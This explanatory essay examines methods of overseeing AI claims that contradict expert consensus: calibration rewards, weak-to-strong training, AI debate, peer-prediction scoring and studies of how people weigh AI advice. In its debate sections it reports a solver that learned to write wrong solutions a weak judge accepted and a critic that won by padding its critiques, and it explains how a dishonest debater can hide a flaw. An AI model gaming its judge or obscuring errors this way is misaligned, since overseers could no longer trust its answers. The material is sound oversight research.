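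### Rewarding calibration

A developer can also train a model to state its confidence and reward it for getting that right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to high rewards. Their model gave an answer and a confidence *q*, and the reward was

1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer, and −*q*² for a wrong one

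A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 30% confidence, a right answer earns 0.51 and a wrong one loses 0.09. If the model is calibrated and its answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is *p*². The model therefore does best by giving the most likely answer and being honest about how likely it is.

The logarithmic score would fail here, although it is proper. A model can always give a nonsensical answer with 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated and earns zero. With the Brier term, any honest attempt has an expected reward above zero. With a logarithmic term of the same weight, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.19, so the model would do better to be wrong on purpose. The same is true of any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

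Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. After ordinary right-or-wrong training, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average, and separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. With the calibration reward, the gap was 3 points, and accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% compared with 63.0% after ordinary training. In a similar experiment with mathematics problems, the gap fell from 26 points to 10.

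The improvement was smaller on subjects the training didn't cover. On six other sets of questions, the gap averaged 40 points before any reinforcement learning. Ordinary training made the model's confidence less trustworthy, raising the average to 46 points. Training with the calibration reward instead reduced it to 21, which is still a large error. Contrarian claims are likely to be unlike most training questions, so an overseer should expect this kind of training to help less with them than the 3-point gap suggests.

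Several groups have built on the method. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) used a plain Brier reward as a baseline, which showed the same weakness, with a gap of 16 points on trivia similar to the training questions and 33 on school mathematics. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning as well as its final figure. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to reason about a distribution of answers, because standard training can concentrate most of the probability on one. That seems promising for disputes, since an AI that gives its own answer 60% and the experts' answer 35% gives an overseer much more information than one that names only its preferred answer.

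### When the consensus is the answer key

All these rewards depend on a grader who knows the truth. For many questions nobody does, and the answer key contains what experts believe. Suppose an AI has good reason to give a claim a 90% probability, but the key lists it as false because experts believe it is. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, the AI loses 0.81 if it answers "true" with 90% confidence and earns 1 if it answers "false" with full confidence. A proper scoring rule can't correct this, because it would reward the AI for reporting the probability that the key lists the claim as true, rather than the probability that the claim is true.

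Grading against even a good answer key can penalise correct answers. By the earlier formula, an AI that is right 95% of the time is correct in 37% of its disputes with a key that is right 97% of the time, but the grader will penalise it in all of them. If the graders' first marks for GPT-6 Astra's physics answers had been used as training rewards, the model would have learned to reproduce the specialists' errors.

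Forecasting contests can have this problem even when the outcomes are known. Srinivasan and colleagues worry that luck decides too many contests. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who sensibly said 6% gets a very bad score. Their method scores each forecaster against a weighted combination of the others' forecasts, with weights learned from how other questions turned out. On real forecasting data, it predicted who would do well on new questions better than the usual scoring did. But if one AI says 90% and everyone else says 3%, the AI will be scored against a combined forecast of about 3%, and its penalty will be about 0.76 whether or not the event happens. The method can reduce the role of luck among forecasters with similar information, but it is a poor way to find a lone dissenter who knows something the others don't.

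An AI trained on an answer key based on expert consensus may also look more trustworthy than it is, because it will nearly always agree with the experts and an overseer may mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

### Letting a strong model disagree with a weak supervisor

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether a model could learn to outperform the source of its training labels. They trained a small model, standing in for human supervisors, on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much stronger model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes. They measured how much the student closed the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60%, the student 75% and the strong model trained on correct answers 90%, the student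 has recovered half the gap.

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but they also copied some of the supervisors' errors. When a student was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned to imitate those errors. Burns and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective that strengthened the student's confidence in its own answers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that this term compares the student's prediction with the same prediction rounded to yes or no. Suppose the supervisor gives a claim 10% and the student gives it 90%. Ordinary training pulls the student toward 10%. The added term rounds the student's 90% to 100%, so if it has the same weight as the ordinary term, the target becomes the average of 10% and 100%, or 55%, and the student can still rate the claim as more likely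 true than false.

On 22 language tasks, with the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the term raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly by making the student agree less with the supervisor on questions the supervisor got wrong. But it made smaller students slightly worse. When students learned to predict which answers people prefer, using data from ChatGPT's training, those without the term recovered only about 10% of the gap.

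Unlike a proper scoring rule, this term makes the student more confident in its own answer whether or not that answer is right, so it helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor. Burns and colleagues also warned that small models' mistakes may differ from those people would make when supervising a superhuman system, and that their student models had already been trained on a lot of human writing about similar tasks. Expert errors may be especially easy to imitate, because that writing repeats them thousands of times.

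Later work has been less encouraging about the term. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) tried it on much smaller models from the GPT-2 family, with a weight of only 0.2, and found a slight improvement. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines students that learn people's preferences in one domain and then judge answers in another, where earlier gains may not carry over. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that success with noisy or substitute rewards depends largely on what the model is like before reinforcement learning, including whether its written reasoning supports its answers. Models that reached a high reward quickly had often memorised answers instead of learning to work them out. An overseer should suspect memorisation too if an AI keeps improving against the experts' key but not on questions with known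 outcomes.

*Trust Functions* (2026) trains a predictor to estimate from the weak teacher's internal activity whether each of its labels is correct, so that the student can learn from the labels that are probably correct. Nobody can read the internal activity of a panel of engineers like this, but a water company could still separate its labels by source. It could train its AI first on the mains that a crew has dug up, then on those that the engineers judged from a sensor log.

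## Can debate help when no one can check the answer?

A scoring rule needs an outcome, and an answer key needs someone who knows the answers. An overseer who has neither can still have a second AI attack the first one's claim, and then judge the argument. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). In its simplest form:

1. Two equally capable models take opposite answers to a question.
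2. They argue over several rounds, and each can respond to what the other has said.
3. A less able judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which answer is right.
4. If the debate is part of training, the model that convinced the judge gets the reward and the other loses by the same amount.

Debate rests on the premise that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. The judge can know far less than the debaters because the argument narrows as it goes on. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program. Its opponent says that one function returns a wrong value. The debaters trace the function, dispute one step of the trace, and end up disagreeing about which version of a code library the program uses, which a person can check without understanding the rest.

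Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. In most experiments the adviser defends a randomly chosen answer, so the answer it defends is wrong about half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

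### What a judge at 3% rewards

Suppose the judge starts from the experts' 3% and rules for whichever side seems more likely at the end. If a single adviser is rewarded for convincing the judge and can choose its side, it should nearly always side with the experts, because the judge already agrees with them. Training it this way would teach it sycophancy. If the adviser can't choose its side, the same reward teaches it to be persuasive whether or not its answer is true.

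Debate at least guarantees that someone argues for the unpopular claim. But if the judge starts out giving that claim a 3% chance of being true, a truthful dissenter needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 32 to raise it above 50%. If its arguments have a ratio of 20, a judge who reasons perfectly will end up at 38% and rule for the experts. The dissenter then gets the same reward as a debater who lied and lost, even though it was right and moved the judge a long way. After enough such debates, a model that can choose its side will stop dissenting.

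An overseer could instead ask the judge for a probability and reward the change in it, so that a move from 3% to 38% counts as a success. This works only if good arguments shift the judge's probability more than bad ones do.

### Judges who already have an opinion

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judges couldn't read. Human judges got 88% right, compared with 60% without help. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weak models judge debates about mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judges could see in full, and found that debate helped less. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate's advantage also weakens in reading tests when the judge can see the text, so some of the gain probably came from retrieving evidence. In Ned Hall's terms, debate seems better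 at getting information out of a database expert than at showing that an analyst expert is right.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges with strong views on COVID-19, half mainstream scientific and half sceptical. The judges first decided whether a claim was true, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or a single copy arguing for a randomly chosen answer, and decided again. Each format had 448 sessions.

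Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with a single adviser it slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%. The reported results also allow a calculation of how often judges changed their answers:

| | Judges who began wrong and switched | Judges who began right and switched |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 45% | 15% |
| Single adviser | 46% | 31% |

Debate corrected no more mistaken judges than a single adviser did, but it misled only half as many of those who had been right. The worst results were among judges with mainstream views who started with the right answer and then heard an adviser argue for a falsehood. About 60% of them gave up the right answer.

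An overseer can treat a change of mind as evidence. In the debates, judges who started out wrong were about three times as likely to change their minds as judges who started out right. If that ratio held for a contrarian claim, an overseer who gave the claim a 3% chance of being true and was then convinced by a debate should raise that to about 8%, however sure they feel. After a conversation with a single adviser, the ratio is only 1.5, so the figure should be about 4%. In the water main example, only being convinced by the debate would justify digging. The ratio may well be different for claims that experts consider improbable, and today's models are probably more persuasive than GPT-4o, both when they are right and when they are wrong.

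The judges' stated confidence was also unreliable after consultancy. Its Brier score was 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. After debates, the score was 0.231.

Rahman and colleagues took their answers from published research, so a judge who moved toward the correct answer also moved toward the expert view. Their study shows that debate can help laypeople recognise what experts have established, but it can't show that debate would lead a panel of experts to accept a true claim they all reject.

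*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation, but its debater was a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The 507 human judges considered unfamiliar subjects such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and about half began with a false belief. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Even after debate, the judges were wrong about 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

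AI judges gained less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold a false belief about the subject. Sonnet 4 then chose the right answer 13% of the time before the debates and 8% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. These results may reflect obedience more than belief, since the researchers told the judges both to keep to an assigned perspective and to revise it if they heard strong reasons. Still, an AI judge that came to hold the consensus view in training could be just as hard to persuade.

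Discussion among AI judges helped only if the judges were different models. In panels of seven copies of Sonnet 4, minority judges gave up their answer 16.5% of the time when they were right and 8.6% of the time when they were wrong. In mixed panels, they did so 11.1% of the time when right and 27.8% when wrong. An overseer who wants a panel to consider a lone dissenter's view fairly should avoid filling it with copies of one model.

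### What a critic adds

The debaters in those experiments had to defend whichever side they were given. Elasky and colleagues instead let one model propose an answer and a critic agree or disagree with it. This makes the comparison with consultancy fairer, because the single adviser never has to argue for an answer it would not endorse. The team tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming problems and abstract logic puzzles.

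The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer can test for both conditions on old cases. Further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit, so a single critique may be enough.

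The critic mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers, and hardly changed how often they rejected right ones. This helps an overseer who receives hundreds of false contrarian claims, but hardly makes them more likely to accept the rare true one.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to supply the training reward. One of Google's Gemini models, the solver, worked on difficult mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged its solutions without an answer key. When the judge saw only the solution, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic, whose reward rose by as much as the solver's fell, kept the judge reliable for much longer. It also raised the solver's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained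 on the true answers.

But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate, even against correct solutions, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though they concede that a short critique may leave out explanations the judge needs. A truthful dissenter could face the same kind of opponent before a judge who already gives its claim only a 3% chance of being true.

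### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A debate narrows to the decisive point only if one of the debaters can find it. In the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020, a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into parts so difficult that neither side can tell which part is false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Take a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. A dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false but has to guess which to challenge. Suppose the dishonest debater makes ten ranges, then divides the chosen range into ten twice more, and only one range in ten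 contains a factor each time. The honest debater will find the flaw only one time in 1,000.

Long contrarian arguments can be hard to judge, even in a debate. If an AI defends its claim in 400 steps and its opponent can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, the judge can't tell whether the opponent is right but unable to find the mistake, or has no case. A judge who rejects all such arguments will reject some true claims, but can be fooled by a well-hidden error if they accept them.

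#### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol in which the opponent doesn't need to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, defends an answer, and the other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities:

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator says how probable the claim is.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
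3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. The prover gains if these imply that its complaint was correct, and loses if they imply the opposite.
4. The prover picks a subclaim, and the two repeat steps 2 and 3 on it, with the stakes rising each round.
5. In the last round a person judges a claim small enough to check, and the estimator's latest probability has to stand up to that judgement.

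Suppose a claim depends on four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 75% chance of being true while maintaining that they can't all be true. If the prover picks one at random and says that 75% is too low, it will gain 0.25 three times in four and lose 0.75 one time in four. Its average gain is zero, so it no longer benefits from hiding the flaw.

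The proof that honesty wins depends on several assumptions. The person must be right about the small claims at the end, and the prover must know the answer to every subclaim it uses. Training also has to find strategies close to the best ones. The most restrictive assumption is *stability*, which means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, for some small number ρ. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

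If the argument isn't stable, an honest estimator can still stop a dishonest prover from profiting, using computation comparable to the prover's. That holds only when each claim splits into a few parts, because the upper limit on the estimator's computation grows more than eightfold with every extra subclaim. This protection also means that a truthful prover will lose if none of its arguments is stable. Wegener's case for continental drift might have done fairly well, since it drew on several kinds of evidence and could have survived an error in any one of them. A long proof in which every step is essential is poorly suited to this method, but a formal proof checker can check it.

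The protocol also makes the judge's prior less important. A judge who gives the main claim a 3% chance of being true may have no opinion about the small claim at the end of the debate. So far, the protocol is supported by a mathematical proof but not by experiments. An early version of the proof defined stability wrongly, which made the main theorem incorrect, and three later co-authors found and fixed the error.

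*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) warns that a judge may be unable to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie once both are beyond the judge's own reasoning. It proposes a different approach, in which AIs work through their disagreement as people do in mediation. This removes the incentive to win at any cost, but two AIs can settle on a mistake they share.

### Rewarding answers without knowing the truth

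Some methods score people's answers against other people's answers instead of using debate. In *reciprocal scoring*, the organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate with each other, and asks each forecaster to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and report honestly, the best way to predict its median is to work out the right answer.

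Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this with 1,284 people who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, a few weeks ahead. The median standardised error (lower is better) was −0.52 for those with a reciprocal prize, −0.53 for those with a prize for matching the real outcomes, and −0.34 for those with no accuracy prize. On a measure that covered the whole range of each forecast, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the group scored on outcomes.

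The test was easier than real use would be because the reciprocal group had to match a panel of superforecasters whose own prize depended on the outcomes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that this setup is closer to a related method than to reciprocal scoring.

In a second study, two teams of proven forecasters used the full method to estimate how many lives 13 policies against COVID-19 would save. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They also expected about 280,000 American deaths in 2020, but nearly 379,000 people died. Their agreement showed that the method gives consistent answers, but both teams still made the same error.

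For a contrarian claim, the bigger problem is the incentive to match the consensus. Suppose an AI has good evidence for a claim and thinks it is 90% likely to be true, but expects the other group's median to be 3%. If that expectation is right, reporting 90% would give it a squared error of 0.76, and reporting 3% would give it an error of zero. Even if it thinks there is a 10% chance that the other group will find the same evidence and move to 90%, the report that minimizes its expected squared error is only 11.7%.

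Karger and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But whoever finds it also has to persuade enough teammates to move the median, and an AI's most valuable discoveries may be ones that nobody else would make. If both groups consist of copies of the same AI, they can also give matching answers without doing any work.

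#### Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) can reward an informed minority. It collects the same two things as the surprisingly popular method, an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, but uses them to reward people rather than to choose an answer. The main part of a person's score is

ln(actual share who gave that person's answer / typical predicted share)

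where the typical predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A second part rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose a water company asks 100 engineers whether an AI is right about a faulty type of joint. Fifteen say yes and predict that 10% will say yes. The other 85 say no and predict that 4% will say yes. The typical prediction for "yes" is 4.6%, so each engineer who said yes scores ln(15/4.6), or about 1.2, while each who said no scores about −0.1. Under reciprocal scoring, the fifteen would score best by predicting the majority's view.

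People can expect to be rewarded for honesty because those who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people think it is. An engineer who has seen a joint fail will assume that some colleagues have too, and so will expect "yes" to be more common than people in general predict.

Like the surprisingly popular method, the truth serum can favour a minority that is wrong. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the truth serum as a training reward, cites two conditions that Prelec identified as weakening the incentive to be honest. One is public knowledge of how many people hold each view, and the other is people giving the same answer for different reasons. Both are common when an AI contradicts a well-known consensus. The paper also describes a training group that scored too well because its answers had all become the same while its predictions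 still differed. A model trained this way could therefore earn rewards for repeatedly giving the same answer.

### Matching the method to the claim

Debate is most useful for contrarian claims that break down into steps someone can check. If an AI says that the engineers have misread a pressure log, a critic can dispute one reading and an engineer can look it up. The engineers' 3% estimate then hardly matters, because it wasn't about that reading. If the steps are mathematical, a formal proof checker can verify them better than any judge.

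When events will eventually settle a claim, a debate can help a water company decide whether to dig before then. If the company also records when a debate changed an engineer's mind and who turned out to be right, it can eventually replace the ratio of three from the COVID-19 study with its own. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios that nobody can score objectively. Reciprocal scoring can make people think harder about such questions, but if the experts believe 3%, it will most likely produce an estimate close to 3%.

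Some claims have no checkable steps and no outcome to wait for, such as the claim that a city would have had fewer bursts over the past twenty years if it had bought different pipes. A judge's verdict will then depend heavily on what the judge believed beforehand. A truth serum poll might turn up engineers who agree with the AI, and the company should then ask them why. If one mentions an old inspection report, the company has something to check. If none can point to anything, the company should keep its estimate close to 3% unless the AI has been right about similar claims before.

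## Do human overseers weigh such claims well?

A company may have a good rule for weighing an AI's claims, but a person usually has to apply it. Psychologists have studied for decades how people use advice, mostly from other people, and usually find that people change their minds too little. Some experiments with AI advisers show the same thing, but in others people accept advice that is plainly wrong.

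### The pull of a first answer

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People’s Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of historical events, showed them another student's estimates, and let them answer again. He measured how far they moved toward the adviser:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a student thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and the adviser says 1830. On average, students gave advice a weight of 0.27, which would move this student's answer to 1885. The most accurate weights averaged 0.44, which would move it to 1872, closer to the actual date of 1869. Students who knew more history gave advice less weight than the others, 0.20 compared with 0.33.

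The advice still reduced the average error from 56 years to 45, and adding the missing 0.17 to every weight would have improved the answers by only another 3–6%. On such questions, considering a second opinion at all matters more than weighing it exactly. This doesn't hold when the two estimates are 3% and 90%, because giving the 90% estimate a weight of 0.2 produces 20%, while a weight of 0.8 produces 73%.

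In a second experiment, Yaniv varied how far the advice was from the student's first answer. These are the results for the better-informed students, with the last column calculated from the other two:

| Average distance of the advice | Weight of advice | Approximate movement |
|---|---|---|
| 24 years | 0.33 | 8 years |
| 50 years | 0.27 | 14 years |
| 94 years | 0.17 | 16 years |

The weight halved, but the students still changed their estimates more when the advice was further away. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found the same in six experiments. They also found that people often ignore advice very close to their own answer, though it makes them more confident. So an AI claim far from an overseer's own view may get less weight than it deserves and still change the overseer's mind more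 than a closer claim would.

It is well established that people generally give advice too little weight. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combines 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and finds that people gave advice an average weight of 39%, whereas 50% would be best if they and their advisers were equally good. The average was 32% for advisers described as poor and 48% for those described as good. Morin, Jacquet and colleagues, in *Social information use and social information waste*, found 45 studies in which people made too little use of what others knew and four in which they made too much.

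### When discounting is reasonable

The 50% benchmark suits estimates of dates from equally good judges, but not a dispute between an AI and a field of experts. An overseer who moved halfway from 3% to 90% would reach 46.5%, while a likelihood ratio of 16 justifies only 33%. So an overseer who gives the AI less than half the weight isn't necessarily biased.

People with good reason to think they know more than their adviser should also discount the advice, and Bayes' rule allows them to treat the disagreement itself as evidence against the adviser. But Morin and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain why people think they know more than a random peer about something neither has studied. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* offers another defence of discounting: trusting too easily can be disastrous outside the laboratory, so a habit that costs people a little money in an experiment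 may protect them elsewhere.

Yaniv's students had little to fear from their advisers, who were slightly more accurate than they were. He thinks the students discounted the advice because they knew the reasons for their own answers but not for the advisers'. A general reluctance to change one's mind is a less likely explanation, since *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* notes that people consistently favour their prior beliefs when they take advice but not when they update on other evidence.

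One way to detect bias is to keep the quality of the information the same and change only its source. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) did this with 372 Danish doctors, who judged descriptions of patients with possible urinary tract infections before and after seeing a test result. For some doctors the result was an AI's prediction, and for others it was an equally accurate dipstick test. The doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third largely ignored it. Some may have doubted that an unfamiliar tool was that accurate, which would be caution rather than a mistake in reasoning.

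### Radiologists and the same X-ray twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a study first circulated in 2023, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions didn't make them more accurate on average. The best-fitting description of how they used it was

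log-odds with the AI = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × logarithm of the AI's likelihood ratio

If the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's, both weights should be 1. A radiologist who starts at 3% and sees an AI prediction with a likelihood ratio of 16 should then reach 33%. With these weights, the radiologist reaches only 9%. (This stretches the model a little, because the researchers counted any probability below 5% as 5%.)

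But the radiologists and the AI had looked at the same X-ray, so their evidence wasn't independent, and the radiologists seemed to ignore this. Doing so can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. A radiologist sees a shadow and estimates a 60% chance of disease, while the AI estimates 30% from the same shadow. If the AI's estimate were separate evidence, it should raise the radiologist's, because 30% is above the usual 10%. More plausibly, the AI treated the shadow as weaker evidence of disease than the radiologist did, and the radiologist's estimate should fall.

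Using the AI helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when the AI was unsure. It also did harm when the radiologist was already confident that the disease was absent, which is the situation most like an expert at 3%. However, the researchers took the combined opinion of five senior radiologists as the truth, so they would have counted it as an error if a radiologist and the AI were right and all five seniors were wrong.

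### When the AI contradicts a confident person

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, tested something closer to the case of 3% against 90%. They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's answer, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimates. When participants had given a probability of 10% or less and the AI's answer was "over", their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. When their first estimate was only slightly on the opposite side of 50% from the AI's answer, it moved by about 8 points.

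The AI's answer was "over" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who weren't, a likelihood ratio of 2.75. If its errors were independent of the participants', those who started at 2.5% should have moved to only about 7%. So these participants seem to have overreacted, although the radiologists underreacted. But people who were nearly certain about a stranger's age were probably overconfident, so moving to 32% may have been sensible. Over the whole experiment, participants' first answers were on the right side of 50% only 62% of the time, compared with 76% for the AI.

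In one model that fits the averages well, people take "more likely" to mean at least 50% and move their estimate 56% of the way there. A starting estimate of 2.5% would rise to 29%. An overseer who reasons like this will move toward 50% in response to any claim that something is "likely", however weak the evidence for it.

### Teachers and a grade that was too low

In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work graded 5 out of 10, along with a checklist showing which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers received work that deserved an 8, so the grade was too harsh, and others received work that deserved a 2. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the grade and the other half that an AI had.

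When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair grade, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought it came from an AI. The paper's main figure, a 22% larger gap, comes from a regression estimate of 0.30 points, while the raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. When the grade was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference.

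The AI label has a real but modest effect. Teachers who fully corrected the grade would have had a gap of zero, and those who left it alone a gap of 3, so many teachers did not fully correct even a colleague's wrong grade. Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that teachers rated the AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, yet deferred to it more when it was harsh. An institution therefore can't assume that overseers who say they distrust an AI will catch its mistakes.

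Wrong advice can do much more damage on a harder task. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced, so expertise protected them only partly. In experiments described by DHInsights, doctors were no better than laypeople at noticing an AI's classification errors. The doctors also thought a treatment was moderately effective, although patients recovered just as often without it.

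### Confident wording and long explanations

The way an AI presents a claim also affects how much people trust it. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) reviews earlier research showing that people are more willing to follow confident advice. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how likely a language model's answers were to be right. Participants overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

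Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) tested hedging with 404 people who answered medical questions using a fictional AI search engine. When the AI began answers with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. An impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

An accurate confidence score may help people less than expected. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites user studies in which better-calibrated scores didn't help people more. One explanation is that people know things the AI doesn't, so a score that is accurate overall may be wrong when they disagree with the AI.

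### Does AI persuade people of falsehoods as easily as truths?

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Thomas Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory. A version without safeguards raised belief about as much as it lowered belief, and the standard version did nearly as well. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories.

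Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) found a similar danger with quiz questions, but their figures also suggest that the truth has some advantage. People who took the quiz alone got about 70% right. Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised this to about 82% when it argued for correct answers and lowered it to about 55% when it argued for wrong ones. The fall is larger than the rise, but people had more right answers to lose. The model corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong, and turned wrong about 22% of those that would have been right. The ratio between these is about 1.9, which is only a rough guide because both figures are net changes. If it held for a contrarian claim, finding the AI convincing would justify raising the probability that the claim is true from 3% to about 6%. The earlier experiment with a single AI adviser on COVID-19 claims gave a ratio of 1.5.

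Making a model more persuasive may reduce this advantage. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the training and prompting methods that most increased persuasion also tended to make the models' statements less accurate. The most persuasive models filled their arguments with more factual claims than an overseer can check during a conversation.

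Telling people that an AI wrote a message doesn't seem to help them weigh it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policies. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports that these messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert. The experiment didn't compare true messages with false ones.

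### Why the results point both ways

Part of the disagreement comes from the design of the experiments. The teachers saw only wrong grades, so they could show too much trust in the AI but never too little. Yaniv's advisers were about as good as his students, so a student who ignored them usually lost accuracy.

Order probably matters too. Yaniv's students and the Danish doctors answered before they saw the advice, and then stayed close to their own answers. The teachers saw the wrong grade before choosing their own, and many stayed close to it. Both groups may have been anchoring on the first answer they had. But order can't explain everything. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) asked British family doctors to estimate hypothetical patients' cancer risk before showing them a validated calculator's estimate. On average, the doctors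 gave the calculator's estimate as much weight as their own, and only slightly less when the two conflicted.

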